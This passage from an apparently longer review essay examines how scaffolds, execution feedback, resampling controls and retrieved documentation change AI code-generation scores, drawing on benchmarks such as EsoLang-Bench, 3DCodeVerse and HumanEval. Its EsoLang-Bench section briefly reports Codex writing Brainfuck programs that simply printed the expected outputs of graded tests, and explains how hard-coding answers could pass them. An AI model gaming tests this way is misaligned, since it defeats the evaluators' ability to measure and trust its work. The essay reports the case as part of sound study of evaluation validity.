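Scaffolds that combine returned images with many other aids produce much larger gains. In *MARC*, Yang, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs for mechanisms such as scissor lifts, whose parts must move together without colliding or coming apart. Their scaffold provides a library for describing joints and a numerical solver that calculates how each part moves and reports which joint failed and in what position. The scaffold also compares rendered views with the reference pictures. If the scaffold finds a fault, the model tests possible causes, plans a repair, carries it out and checks it, and the solver runs the mechanism through the same movement again.

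A mechanism counts as a success only if its essential parts and connections are right and it completes the whole movement. When Kimi-K3 wrote each program directly, none of the 20 succeeded, but with the full scaffold 12 did. GPT-6 Astra's successes rose from 6 of 19 to all 19. The programs it wrote directly had already met 97.2% of the structural requirements, so a test of only the parts and their connections would have shown almost no room for improvement.

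Yang and colleagues state that this comparison measures the whole system, not any single component. Their further tests with Kimi-K3 give a partial breakdown. Eight of the 20 mechanisms worked before any correction, and correction added four more, so two thirds of the gain came from the library, the solver and the instructions for using them.

In another test, the model still corrected its programs, but the scaffold withheld information about which joint each failure involved. Only 9 of the 20 mechanisms succeeded, one more than without correction. They met 85.7% of structural requirements, compared with 100% without correction. Unless these runs started from worse drafts, the model was breaking connections that had been correct. Successful correction seems to have depended on knowing where the fault was. Unlike a picture, a traceback gives this location. But with only 20 objects, each success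 changes the success rate by five percentage points, and no test removed only the images.

### Tuning the judge and the generator in turn

In *3DCodeVerse*, a coding model writes the code, and a second model, the judge, scores the renders against a list of criteria without access to the code. Software also measures gaps and collisions between parts. If a seat floats 12 mm above its legs, for example, the scaffold sends the coding model an instruction to lower it by 12 mm. When the measurements show that all the parts connect properly, the scaffold discards any report from the judge that a part is floating.

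In one published run, the task was to make a three-legged wooden stool. The first version scored 0.410 out of 1, and the scaffold generated nine repair tasks. Eight came from the measurements and the ninth from a required dimension, so none depended on the judge's reading of the images. The next version scored 0.844.

Gao and colleagues developed the judge and the rest of the scaffold in alternation. They first kept the generator fixed and had the judge score a bank of stored objects repeatedly. They then revised its prompts, camera views and scoring rules to reduce

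L_J = average over objects of [ Var(s) + λρ ],

where Var(s) is the variance of an object's score across repeated judgements, ρ is the number of claims that the measurements contradict, and λ sets how much those claims count. Next they kept the judge fixed and revised the generator to increase

U_H = average judged score − μ · (workflow failures),

where μ sets the weight of failures such as programs that do not build.

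Neither formula contains a human opinion. A judge that gave every object the same score and made no claims would reduce L_J to zero, so the team also requires the judge to stay sensitive to differences in quality. A rise in U_H shows that the generator has become better at satisfying this judge. Only a measure from outside the loop can show whether it has also become better at building objects.

The main evaluation is only partly independent of the scaffold. It uses the same judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the same scoring design as the scaffold, but it rebuilds every object from its code and hides the generator's plans and history from the judge. In blind votes, people preferred the scaffold's objects to those from the same model's ordinary coding agent in 69% to 89% of comparisons, depending on the model. The improvement is therefore real, but its size in points depends heavily on the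 scoring rules. Claude Design, an Anthropic product, scored 37.4 out of 100, while Claude Opus 5.5 writing code in a single pass scored 77.2, even though their objects matched the prompts almost equally well by SigLIP-2 (0.1438 and 0.1437). Removing the penalties, the score limits and one criterion about scale shrank the gap between them from 40 points to 22. Many of those limits come from the same geometric checks that the scaffold's agents can run while they work.

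The main test on objects also used no rounds of refinement, so its gains came from planning, measuring tools and build repairs, without the judge's critiques. In a separate study of objects with moving parts, the scaffold ran up to four rounds of refinement and kept the highest-scoring version. The average score rose from 0.605 for the first version to 0.789 for the selected version.

Some of that rise could come from choosing the best of several versions. In 12 pairs of repeated runs on such objects, the difference between two runs had a standard deviation of 0.225, which implies about 0.16 for a single run. If scores were normally distributed, the best of five independent attempts would average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 0.185, compared with the observed 0.184. This calculation is rough because scores cannot exceed 1 and some runs stop before the fifth version.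 Still, having the same judge choose among five independent attempts might have worked about as well as four rounds of critique and repair.

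## Interpreter and compiler feedback in languages with little training data

Models that wrote Blender scripts already knew Python and usually lacked only a few names that had changed between versions, so an error message was often enough for them to fix the script. Feedback has to supply far more information when a model has seen little of the language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on ordinary programming problems in such languages. Even with five rounds of feedback, no model solved more than 9 of the 80 problems in any language. Three months later, the same research group reported that a coding agent had solved 319 of 320 problems.

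### Ordinary problems in rare languages

A high score on Python problems may come from reasoning or from recalling similar programs in the training data. To separate the two, Sharma and Chopra kept the problems simple and changed the language. Their 80 problems span four levels of difficulty, from printing "Hello World" to finding the survivor of a counting-out game. The strongest models solve all of them in Python.

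The five target languages are esoteric languages, which people invent as challenges or jokes and rarely use for real work. They have 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer public GitHub repositories than Python. Sharma and Chopra argue that AI companies have no commercial reason to train models on these languages. A model that can reason about programs should be able to apply loops and conditions under new rules, while a model that mostly recalls code should fail.

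Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move a pointer along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. Befunge-98 arranges its commands on a grid, and the program can run through them in any of four directions. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has no variables, only functions applied to other functions. A Shakespeare program looks like the script of a play.

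This Brainfuck program adds two single-digit numbers, such as "2 3":

```
,>,,
[-<+>]
++++++++[-<------>]
<.
```

Each comma reads one character into the current cell, and the arrows move between cells. The first line stores the "2", skips the space and stores the "3". The second line adds the second cell to the first by counting the second down and the first up. Computers store the digit "0" as the number 48, "1" as 49 and so on, so the sum is 48 too high. The third line subtracts 6 eight times, and the last line prints the result.

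The program prints "5" for "2 3", but for "5 7" it prints "<", which has character code 60 (48 + 12). A correct program has to read numbers of any length, handle minus signs, and turn the sum back into separate digits, all of which takes one line in Python.

Even tests in languages with little training data don't fully separate recall from reasoning. "Hello World" is a well-known Brainfuck program, and Codex solved that problem on its first attempt with a standard version.

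### Feedback that includes the graded tests

After each attempt, Sharma and Chopra's scaffold runs the program on the six test cases that decide the score. For each test, the model receives the input, the expected output, the actual output, an error type, and up to 1,024 characters of the error stream, where the interpreter prints its messages. The error type shows whether the interpreter rejected the program or the program crashed, printed the wrong output, or passed. The model can rewrite the program up to five times, and the loop stops early if all six tests pass.

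Compiler feedback helps a model much less than seeing the expected outputs. A compiler can report that a program breaks the rules of the language, but not whether it prints the right output. In Brainfuck, an interpreter can reject almost nothing except unmatched brackets, so ordinary error messages would rarely help. Expected outputs show the model exactly where its program goes wrong, but they also give it the correct answers.

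One of the hardest problems asks who survives when N people stand in a circle and every Kth person leaves. Its six test inputs are "5 2", "7 3", "1 1", "6 1", "10 2" and "4 2". A program could pass without simulating the game by checking the first two characters and printing a stored answer for each case. Codex tried a cruder version of this in Brainfuck after failing to add two integers, writing programs that always printed "12" or "0", the expected outputs of two of the addition tests.

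In the May 2026 revision of their paper, Sharma and Chopra say the six tests were withheld from the model. That can only be true of the first prompt, because the feedback contains all six. In the March version, the first prompt listed them too.

The leak probably barely inflated the scores, since no model solved any of the 60 problems above the easiest level under any condition. But it makes the failures more striking, because the models had the answers to the graded tests and still could not write programs that printed them.

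### Scores in five languages

The single-turn prompt contained a manual for the language. A second condition added three example programs. In self-scaffolding, the model used the feedback described above to correct its own program. Another condition added a critic, a second model call that read the feedback and gave written advice. The last condition was a version of ReAct, in which one call wrote a plan, another translated it into the target language, and a third analysed the failures.

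The table adds up the problems solved by all five models, out of 400 in each language.

| Language | Single-turn | Three examples | Self-scaffolding | With critic | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 8 | 9 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| Befunge-98 | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 | 19 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlambda | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shakespeare | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Total (of 2,000) | 26 | 31 | 46 | 30 | 32 |

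Self-scaffolding raised the total from 1.3% to 2.3%. The largest gain was in Befunge-98, where GPT-5.2 went from solving 2 of 80 problems to solving 9. Some of these gains may come from the extra attempts, because the loop allowed up to six programs and the single-turn condition allowed one. In the revised version, Sharma and Chopra also drew eight independent samples per problem, and every model stayed at 0% in three of the five languages, so more attempts alone were evidently not enough in those languages.

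The critic used twice as many model calls as self-scaffolding but did no better. Sharma and Chopra suggest that a critic that also doesn't know the language adds noise to feedback that was already precise.

Two coding agents that could run the interpreter themselves did slightly better in Brainfuck, where Codex solved 11 of 80 problems and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 solved 10. Each solved 7 in Befunge-98, fewer than GPT-5.2 solved with the simple loop.

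The remaining errors differed by language. In GPT-5.2's single-turn attempts, the interpreter rejected 90% to 100% of the Whitespace and Unlambda programs, but only 15% to 20% of those in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, where wrong output was more common. The EsoLang-Bench website instead classifies 93.4% of Befunge-98 errors as runtime failures, such as infinite loops. Most Brainfuck failures came from problems that involve reading or printing decimal numbers. Sharma and Chopra concluded that if a model had not learned this pattern in training, "no amount of iteration or retrieval" could produce it.

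The zeros in Whitespace must have a different cause, some failure in producing or handling the characters. The three example programs in each prompt were solutions to benchmark problems. For Whitespace, they printed "Hello World", added two integers, and summed the numbers from 1 to N. A model could have solved 3 of the 80 problems by copying them, which requires no reasoning, but no model solved any.

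Sharma and Chopra found that models wrapped their Whitespace programs in visible text, such as formatting marks or an English introduction. The interpreter rejected these replies, although under the language's rules it should ignore visible characters. The programs might have failed even if it had, because the spaces and line breaks in an introduction would count as commands. Scaffolds also commonly trim blank space from the ends of a reply, which would delete a correct Whitespace program entirely. Sharma and Chopra checked that models can represent such programs as tokens, and they attribute the scores of zero to a lack of training data.

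### Coding agents on the same problems

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) returned to the benchmark in June to test six coding agents. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through each language's 80 problems in one session, with a short reference card for the language and unlimited use of the interpreter. It could keep files from earlier problems and submit up to three programs per problem. After each submission, it saw how many of the six tests had passed, but not their inputs or expected outputs.

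| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% |

Most of these agents scored far higher than the models in March, although they had less information about the graded tests. Whitespace went from the hardest language to the easiest. An agent with a file system can write a Python program that prints the invisible characters instead of typing them in its reply. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an 84-line translator for Whitespace before it attempted the first problem.

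In Brainfuck, the same agent wrote its first three programs by hand. The fourth problem was adding two integers, on which Codex had failed ten times in March. Opus 4.6's handwritten program of 1,884 characters also failed. The agent then wrote a Python library that tracked the memory cells and stored numbers as decimal digits, and used it to generate a Brainfuck program of 24,500 characters, which passed all six tests. It reused the library on later problems. Sharma and Chopra had thought that iteration could not produce this pattern, but here it did.

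To measure how much writing Python generators helped, Sharma and colleagues made the two strongest agents write Brainfuck directly. Opus 4.6 then solved 27 problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. The researchers enforced the restriction partly by removing command-line access, which may also have deprived the agents of other help. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python, except that Opus 4.6 solved only 55 problems with Rust.

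The method also changes what a high score measures. The benchmark set out to isolate the skill of writing programs in an unfamiliar language, but these agents did most of their programming in a familiar one and used a translator to produce the Brainfuck. They still had to work out Brainfuck's rules precisely enough to build the translator.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement since March came from the scaffold and how much from newer models. The March paper's strongest model was GPT-5.2, and its top score was 11.2%. The revised version lists GPT-5.4 instead but reports the same top score and the same two p-values, to three decimal places. New runs would be unlikely to reproduce all three numbers, so they probably still describe the older models. If they did come from GPT-5.4, the scaffold would account for nearly all of the improvement, because the agent that solved 319 problems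 used the same model at the same reasoning setting.

The comparison is cleaner for Kimi because both papers may have tested the same model. Sharma and Chopra tested Kimi K2 Thinking in March, and the June paper labels its agent Kimi K2.5 but lists the identifier for Kimi K2 Thinking. If the identifier is right, the same model solved at most 3 of 320 problems with self-scaffolding and 36 as an agent. Of those 36, 25 were in the Whitespace language.

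### Repair rounds and API context in Lean

Lean is a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and its compiler rejects any program that has mismatched types or isn't guaranteed to finish. Lean has far less public code than Python. In *BRIDGE*, George, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) asked models to solve 178 problems in Lean from LeetCode, a site for practising programming. Solutions had to compile and pass tests, but did not need a proof of correctness.

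The researchers compared three ways of prompting. In direct prompting, the model wrote the Lean program straight away. In functional prompting, it first wrote a solution in the style of functional languages such as Haskell, then translated it into Lean, which is also functional. The third, Double Lean, was a control that produced about as much text as functional prompting, to check that any gain did not come from length alone. The researchers also varied two kinds of help: repair rounds, in which the model could correct a failed program, and API context, which added definitions and descriptions of relevant Lean library functions to the prompt.

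| Prompting style | Solved without repair | Solved with three repair rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 44 | 77 |
| Double Lean | 49 | 81 |
| Functional | 59 | 83 |

Repair reduced functional prompting's lead over direct prompting from 15 problems to 6. George and colleagues report that API context and repair rounds both narrowed the gap without closing it, but a difference of 6 problems out of 178 could easily be chance, so the repaired scores are weak evidence that any gap remains.

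Repair had a much clearer effect. It added 33 problems to the direct score, more than twice the gain from changing the prompting style. Some of those 33 may be due to the extra attempts. George and colleagues found that functional prompting needed about half as many samples to match direct prompting, so drawing more samples in Lean can make up for a worse prompt even without error messages.

Feedback probably helped more in Lean than in the esoteric languages because the models started with more knowledge. They solved about a quarter of the Lean problems without repair, compared with about 1% of those in *EsoLang-Bench*. Lean's compiler also checks far more than a Brainfuck interpreter. When a program has a type error, the compiler normally reports the type it expected and the type it found, so the model can see what to change.

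### Whether failure with feedback shows a missing ability

The later experiments make it possible to check several explanations for the models' failure in March other than an inability to do the task. An evaluator who saw only the March results might conclude that the models couldn't do it, because they failed even with a manual, error messages and the expected outputs.

Some models solve more problems when they can use the interpreter more often. Sharma and colleagues limited agents to 3, 5, 15 or 30 uses of the interpreter per problem and compared the results with unlimited use. Opus 4.6 solved more problems in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98 as the limit rose. Sonnet 4.6 improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku 4.5 solved about 4 of the 80 problems in each language at every limit.

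A missing manual is a less likely cause, because every model in March received one, and one of the paper's authors used the same text and the interpreter to write working solutions to most of the problems. The material may still have contained mistakes. Sharma and Chopra print a sample Shakespeare program with the line "You are 72.", and the June reference card lists that line as an example of an invalid statement. Either the interpreter changed between the two studies or one of the documents is wrong.

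Even a perfect manual doesn't supply the routines that a Brainfuck program needs to do anything useful, such as code for printing a decimal number. To test how much these routines mattered, Sharma and colleagues gave three weaker agents either written advice based on Opus 4.6's method or the same advice plus a small library of working Python code. The library contained general tools for generating programs, taken mostly from Opus 4.6's sessions, but no solutions to the benchmark's problems.

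| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

In Brainfuck, Sonnet 4.6 solved 15% of the problems with a manual, unlimited feedback and good advice, and 80% when it also had the library. The lower score underestimates what a user could get from the model, but a stronger model wrote the library, so the higher score doesn't show that Sonnet 4.6 could have built it itself. To estimate Cap(m, b, U), an evaluator needs to know whether the user could obtain such a library, and anyone with access to Opus 4.6 could have had it written.

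Sharma and colleagues moved the two strongest agents from their developers' scaffolds to OpenCode, an independent one, and neither agent lost more than two problems in Brainfuck or Befunge-98. All of these scaffolds let the agent write and run Python, which the March loop did not. Being able to run Python probably raised the Whitespace score from zero to nearly perfect.

Haiku 4.5 provides the strongest evidence of a missing ability. Even with the manual, unlimited runs, the advice and the library, it solved only 7 problems in Brainfuck and 4 in Befunge-98. But it solved 65 of 80 in Whitespace, so these results don't show that it is generally unable to program in an unfamiliar language.

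## Better information or one more attempt: tests on Python problems

A model that repairs a failed program has three things it lacked the first time: an error message, a draft to work from and another attempt. 3DCodeBench's breakdown of its recovered scripts could not fully separate their effects. Researchers have since run the missing controls on short Python problems, where attempts take little compute and tests can check every answer. Most of them use HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems that each ask for one function, or MBPP, a larger set of short problems from crowd workers. For small models, the extra attempt explains most of the gain, and the error message adds little or nothing. For larger models, there is less evidence and the results are more mixed.

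### Controls for each part of a retry

Resampling controls for the extra attempt. A researcher can also show the model its failed program and tell it only that the program was wrong. Comparing this with resampling gives the effect of seeing the draft, and comparing it with the full feedback loop gives the effect of the error text. Substituting an empty or irrelevant draft tests whether the model uses the draft's content or benefits only from being asked to review something.

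Experiments that give a model advice also need controls for the advice itself. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tested models that write programs for tasks such as grasping objects. It compared advice matched to the type of failure with fixed advice and with advice meant for other failures. Models recovered about the same number of tasks with each kind. Giving the fixed advice before the first attempt led to similar overall success and used fewer tokens per solved task, so the model did not need to fail first.

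The comparison also has to give both methods the same number of tokens, because a repair usually uses more than a fresh attempt. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems at 1,000 tokens each and solves 50. A repair uses 2,000 tokens, since the prompt contains the failed program and its error, and the model explains the fault before rewriting the code. The model tries to repair each of the 50 failures once and fixes 13, bringing the total to 63 problems solved with 200,000 tokens.

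Resampling gives each of the 50 failures a fresh attempt, which solves 10. A second round solves 6 of the remaining 40, which are harder on average. After both rounds, the model has solved 66 problems in total, using 190,000 tokens.

The loop therefore scores 13 points more than a single attempt and 3 points more than one fresh attempt per failure, but 3 points less than resampling at the same cost. A repair succeeds more often than a fresh attempt (26% against 20%), but not often enough to justify costing twice as much.

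### Execution feedback for very small models

In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) tested models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. One model writes a program, and the scaffold runs it on the benchmark's tests. If the program fails, the same model or a second one receives the problem, the failed program and the traceback, and writes a new version. The loop allows up to three repairs and stops when a program passes. The table shows averages over five runs.

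| Set-up | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, one attempt | 46.7% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B with the loop | 57.3% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B writes, Llama 3.2 3B repairs | 57.1% | 67.2% |
| Best pipeline found by automated search | 59.9% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, one attempt | 81.5% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B with the loop | 85.1% | 71.9% |

McAndrews also used an evolutionary algorithm to search for better pipelines, repeatedly changing and recombining the models, prompts and number of repair stages. Two of the three completed searches ended with the same simple loop. The third added a step in which a model diagnosed the error before the repair. This pipeline solved 98.2 HumanEval problems on average, compared with 94.0 for the simple loop, a difference of about one standard deviation between runs. The search had scored each pipeline only once, on 25 problems, so it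 tended to keep pipelines that had scored well by chance.

The loop mainly fixed programs that crashed. Depending on the set-up, it repaired 50% to 67% of the HumanEval programs that failed because of an undefined name, but only 4% to 24% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. On MBPP, the rates were 25% to 55% and 7% to 35%, respectively. A traceback identifies the undefined name, whereas a failed test shows only that something in the logic is wrong.

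McAndrews concludes that execution feedback is what makes these pipelines work, but the baseline wrote one program per problem while the loop wrote up to four, and there was no resampling control. The loop also used the tests used for grading to decide when to stop. A user without those tests would not know which programs to leave alone, and when McAndrews forced Llama to revise every program, it broke 33 of the 76 that were already correct.

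The published figures allow a rough estimate of what resampling would have achieved. If a model solves problem i with probability pᵢ, the chance that it fails once and then succeeds on a fresh attempt is (1 − pᵢ)pᵢ. This is also the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. If the results on different problems are independent, their variances add up, so

expected problems recovered by one fresh attempt = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = variance of the number solved per run.

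Llama's single-attempt totals had a standard deviation of 3.7 problems on HumanEval and 5.5 on MBPP. The squares of these, about 14 and 30, estimate how many problems one fresh attempt per failure would recover. The loop gained 17 and 30 problems with up to three repairs. Five runs give only a loose estimate of a variance, and the true variances could be about a third as large or three times as large. Still, these figures give no evidence that the tracebacks helped more than a fresh attempt would have.

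### The same loop with the controls added

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) ran the control directly, testing three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests per problem. After a failed first attempt, each model had up to eight retries under one of four conditions.

| Model size | One attempt | Resampling | Failed program, no error text | Failed program and test output | Test output and written diagnosis |
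|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, the loop with test output scored 12.2 points more than a single attempt and 6.1 points less than resampling. It also generated about twice as many tokens as resampling (129,000 against 63,000). The gain over one attempt breaks down as

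12.2 = 18.3 (extra attempts) − 6.1 (seeing the failed program) + 0.0 (test output).

At 7 billion parameters, the differences between the four conditions were not statistically significant. The written diagnosis scored highest there, by 0.8 points, but used 2.5 times as many tokens as resampling.

The test output was a failing input, the expected value and the value the program returned. It came from the same tests that decided the score, which should have favoured the loop. Yet it made no measurable difference at any size compared with telling the model only that its program had failed.

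Verma's explanation is that a model shown its own program tends to edit it instead of trying another approach. When the model could see its failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. Longer prompts don't seem to be the cause, because adding two solved examples from other problems didn't significantly affect first attempts.

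The harm was smaller for models that solved more problems on their first attempt. It was 13.8 points for a DeepSeek model that solved 20% and 1.9 points for the Qwen model that solved 71%. This may be because a stronger model's failed program is usually closer to a correct one, but the trend is based on only six configurations.

Test results can still contain useful information. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) looked only at hard cases, in which eight earlier samples from the same model had all failed, and found 290 across three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each condition allowed four new attempts per case. A case counted as solved only if a program also passed tests that never appeared in any prompt.

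The model solved 26 cases by resampling, but only 8 when it was shown its failed program. Including up to six failed test results with that program raised the number to 26, which only made up for the drop caused by showing the program. Including general programming reminders instead, with the same layout and number of bullet points, raised the number only to 11. The content of the test results therefore seems to have helped, though their advantage over the reminders reversed in a smaller second sample.

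The tie is somewhat surprising, because İşcan chose cases in which resampling had already failed eight times, where an error message should have been most likely to help. But these problems need only ordinary Python, so the message, unlike a Blender error that lists the valid options, could rarely supply a fact about the language that the model didn't know.

### A second model reviews an empty draft

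Some scaffolds have one model review another's work. If the reviewer is the stronger model, the score may rise because it can solve the problem itself. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) separated the effect of review from that of re-solving on 1,054 competitive-programming problems from LiveCodeBench. No condition returned execution feedback, so the experiment isolates the effects of the draft and the second pass.

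In condition x₁, the weaker model answers directly. In x₂, the stronger model reviews and corrects that answer. In x₃, the stronger model answers directly, without a draft. In x₄, it receives the same review prompt as in x₂, but the draft is a placeholder with no solution in it, such as a main function that does nothing. The total gain then splits into three parts:

x₂ − x₁ = (x₃ − x₁) + (x₄ − x₃) + (x₂ − x₄).

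Ning and colleagues call these parts re-solving, scaffold and content. "Scaffold" here means only the review prompt and the placeholder, not all the software around the model.

| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, then GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o mini, then Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| x₁: weaker model answers | 50.6% | 28.5% |
| x₂: stronger model reviews the real draft | 83.9% | 78.1% |
| x₃: stronger model answers directly | 61.1% | 43.1% |
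| x₄: stronger model reviews the placeholder | 87.0% | 86.0% |
| Re-solving (x₃ − x₁) | +10.5 | +14.6 |
| Scaffold (x₄ − x₃) | +25.9 | +42.9 |
| Content (x₂ − x₄) | −3.1 | −7.9 |

GPT-5 mini scored 22.8 points higher when it reviewed the weaker model's program than when it answered directly, but it scored higher still when given an empty function (x₄). The weaker model's code was therefore slightly harmful, though without x₄ it would have looked very useful. The harm grew with difficulty, from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones.

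Ning and colleagues suggest that a placeholder turns free-form solving into completing a program. The model fills in the parts that read input and print output, and returns something that runs. If so, much of the scaffold's effect is on the form of the answer, not the reasoning. Results on easy problems support this: GPT-5 mini solved 74.8% directly and 94.7% with the placeholder, which contains no hint about the algorithm. The model could evidently work out the algorithm for most of the problems it failed when prompted directly. Some of those failures may be faults in the test, caused by how the prompt asked for an answer or how the software ran it.

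The form of the placeholder hardly mattered. A more generic one, without the required function name or the main function, scored 86.4% and 85.1%. But the direct and review prompts also differ in wording, and no condition used the review prompt without a draft, so the benefit may come from the request to correct and improve a solution rather than from the placeholder itself. The benefit also depends on the model, since GPT-4o mini scored 28.2% with the direct prompt and 26.5% with the placeholder.

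Other prompts can also improve results through their form rather than their specific instructions. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) tested a detailed prompt telling a model to try to refute its own program. A model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote at least one correct program out of eight for 56.7% of HumanEval problems with the prompt, compared with 34.8% without it. The figure was also 56.7% with the prompt's section headings alone, and 54.3% with general programming advice of the same length, so an evaluator who tested only the full prompt would have credited its instructions with the whole gain.

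Draft content did help when the stronger model wrote it. GPT-4o mini scored 51.6% when it reviewed programs by Gemini 3 Flash, 25.1 points more than with the placeholder. This fits Verma's finding that how much seeing a draft hurts depends on the draft's quality.

### The self-repair debate since 2023

The question of equal budgets dates back to *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023). Earlier work had mostly compared repair with a single attempt or ignored the extra computation it used. Olausson and colleagues counted every program that a repair loop wrote and compared the loop with the same number of independent samples.

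Repair helped more when the model started from a varied set of first drafts than when it repaired a few drafts repeatedly. GPT-4 was tested on APPS, a set of coding-challenge problems. When it wrote ten programs and repaired each once, its success rate was 5% higher in relative terms than with 20 independent samples. When it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times, its success rate was 3% lower than with 22 samples. GPT-3.5 gained slightly on the same problems, and only with the largest numbers of first drafts.

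Olausson and colleagues traced the weakness to the models' explanations of their own errors. They asked 16 people, nearly all graduate students, to explain what was wrong with 40 failed GPT-4 programs. GPT-4's repairs succeeded 52.6% of the time with these explanations and 33.3% with its own. Its own explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the human ones. Good explanations could therefore make repairs succeed much more often, but GPT-4 often failed to produce them from the test output.

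Later models may be better at repairing their code. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested seven models released in 2024 and 2025, and all of them improved on HumanEval, by 5 to 17 points, when allowed up to four repairs. For four of the models, the paper also compared repair with five independent samples per problem.

| Model | Loop | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
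| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Arimbur concludes that repair becomes the better choice as models grow more capable. Verma's results show the same trend, but Arimbur's evidence is weak. With Llama 3.3 70B, repair solved four more problems than resampling. When Arimbur reran the same repair prompt on this model in another experiment, it solved five fewer problems after two repairs, scoring 87.8% instead of 90.9%. The repair loop also chose the most likely token at every step, while resampling sampled tokens randomly, so the two methods differ in more than the error message.

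Arimbur also reports that the loop always used fewer tokens than resampling, for example 112,000 against 231,000 for Llama 3.3 70B. But the loop stopped at the first success, whereas resampling appears to have drawn all five samples for every problem, or 820 programs of about 280 tokens each. If resampling had also stopped at the first success, and its first sample had failed on about 28 problems, as in the loop, it would have needed at most 276 programs, or about 78,000 tokens. By the same calculation, resampling would also have used fewer tokens than the loop for the other three models.

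Reasoning models, which generate a long chain of thought before they answer, showed the older pattern in a Google DeepMind study. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent solutions with successive retries on 167 LiveCodeBench problems. Independent solutions scored higher for Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller models, even when the models could see errors from the public tests as they retried. The software chose among the independent solutions using the public tests and extra tests written by a model, so their advantage didn't depend on access to the hidden tests.

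Gu and colleagues ruled out prompt length as the main cause. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy at about 62% to 63%. But the model reasoned much less once it could see an earlier answer, and its successive programs were more alike. The study matched the number of solutions rather than tokens, so the retries probably used less computation, and the gap may be smaller with equal computation.

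*To Run or Not to Run* (2026) measured the value of execution feedback by taking it away from coding agents that repair existing programs. When Claude Code could not run any code, the share of problems it solved fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points, and it used 56% to 62% fewer tokens. For Codex, restricting execution saved at most 13% of tokens, because test output added little to its already long prompts.

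## API documentation supplied for uncommon Python libraries

Code for an uncommon Python library depends on many facts the model doesn't know, such as function names and arguments, while ordinary Python problems rarely depend on any. Documentation retrieval gives the model the library's reference pages before its first attempt, so any gain can't come from a second try. It can still come from a flaw in the test, because a reference page may contain the answer.

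### Retrieving pages before writing code

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2022), in *DocPrompting*, divided the work between a retriever and a generator. The retriever compares a request n with every page in a collection D and selects the most similar pages, D̂. The generator then writes code c from the request and the selected pages. The chance of producing a given piece of code is roughly

P(c | D, n) ≈ P(c | D̂, n) · P(D̂ | D, n).

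The first factor is low when the generator can't use the right pages, and the second is low when the retriever picks the wrong ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on shell commands that never appeared in the models' training examples. With retrieved manual pages, T5, a small Google model, named the right command 30.3% of the time, up from 10.0% without them. The pages barely changed how often Codex, an early OpenAI model, wrote the whole command correctly (8.9% to 9.3%), but they raised its score from 22.4% to 32.4% when the researchers told it which command to use. The manual's details seem to have helped Codex mainly once it knew which command it needed.

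The tests also included Python functions that were missing from the training examples. With documentation supplied, CodeT5's first-attempt success rate rose from about 5.5% to 8.3%, a relative gain of 52% but only 2.85 percentage points.

### Four libraries and three conditions

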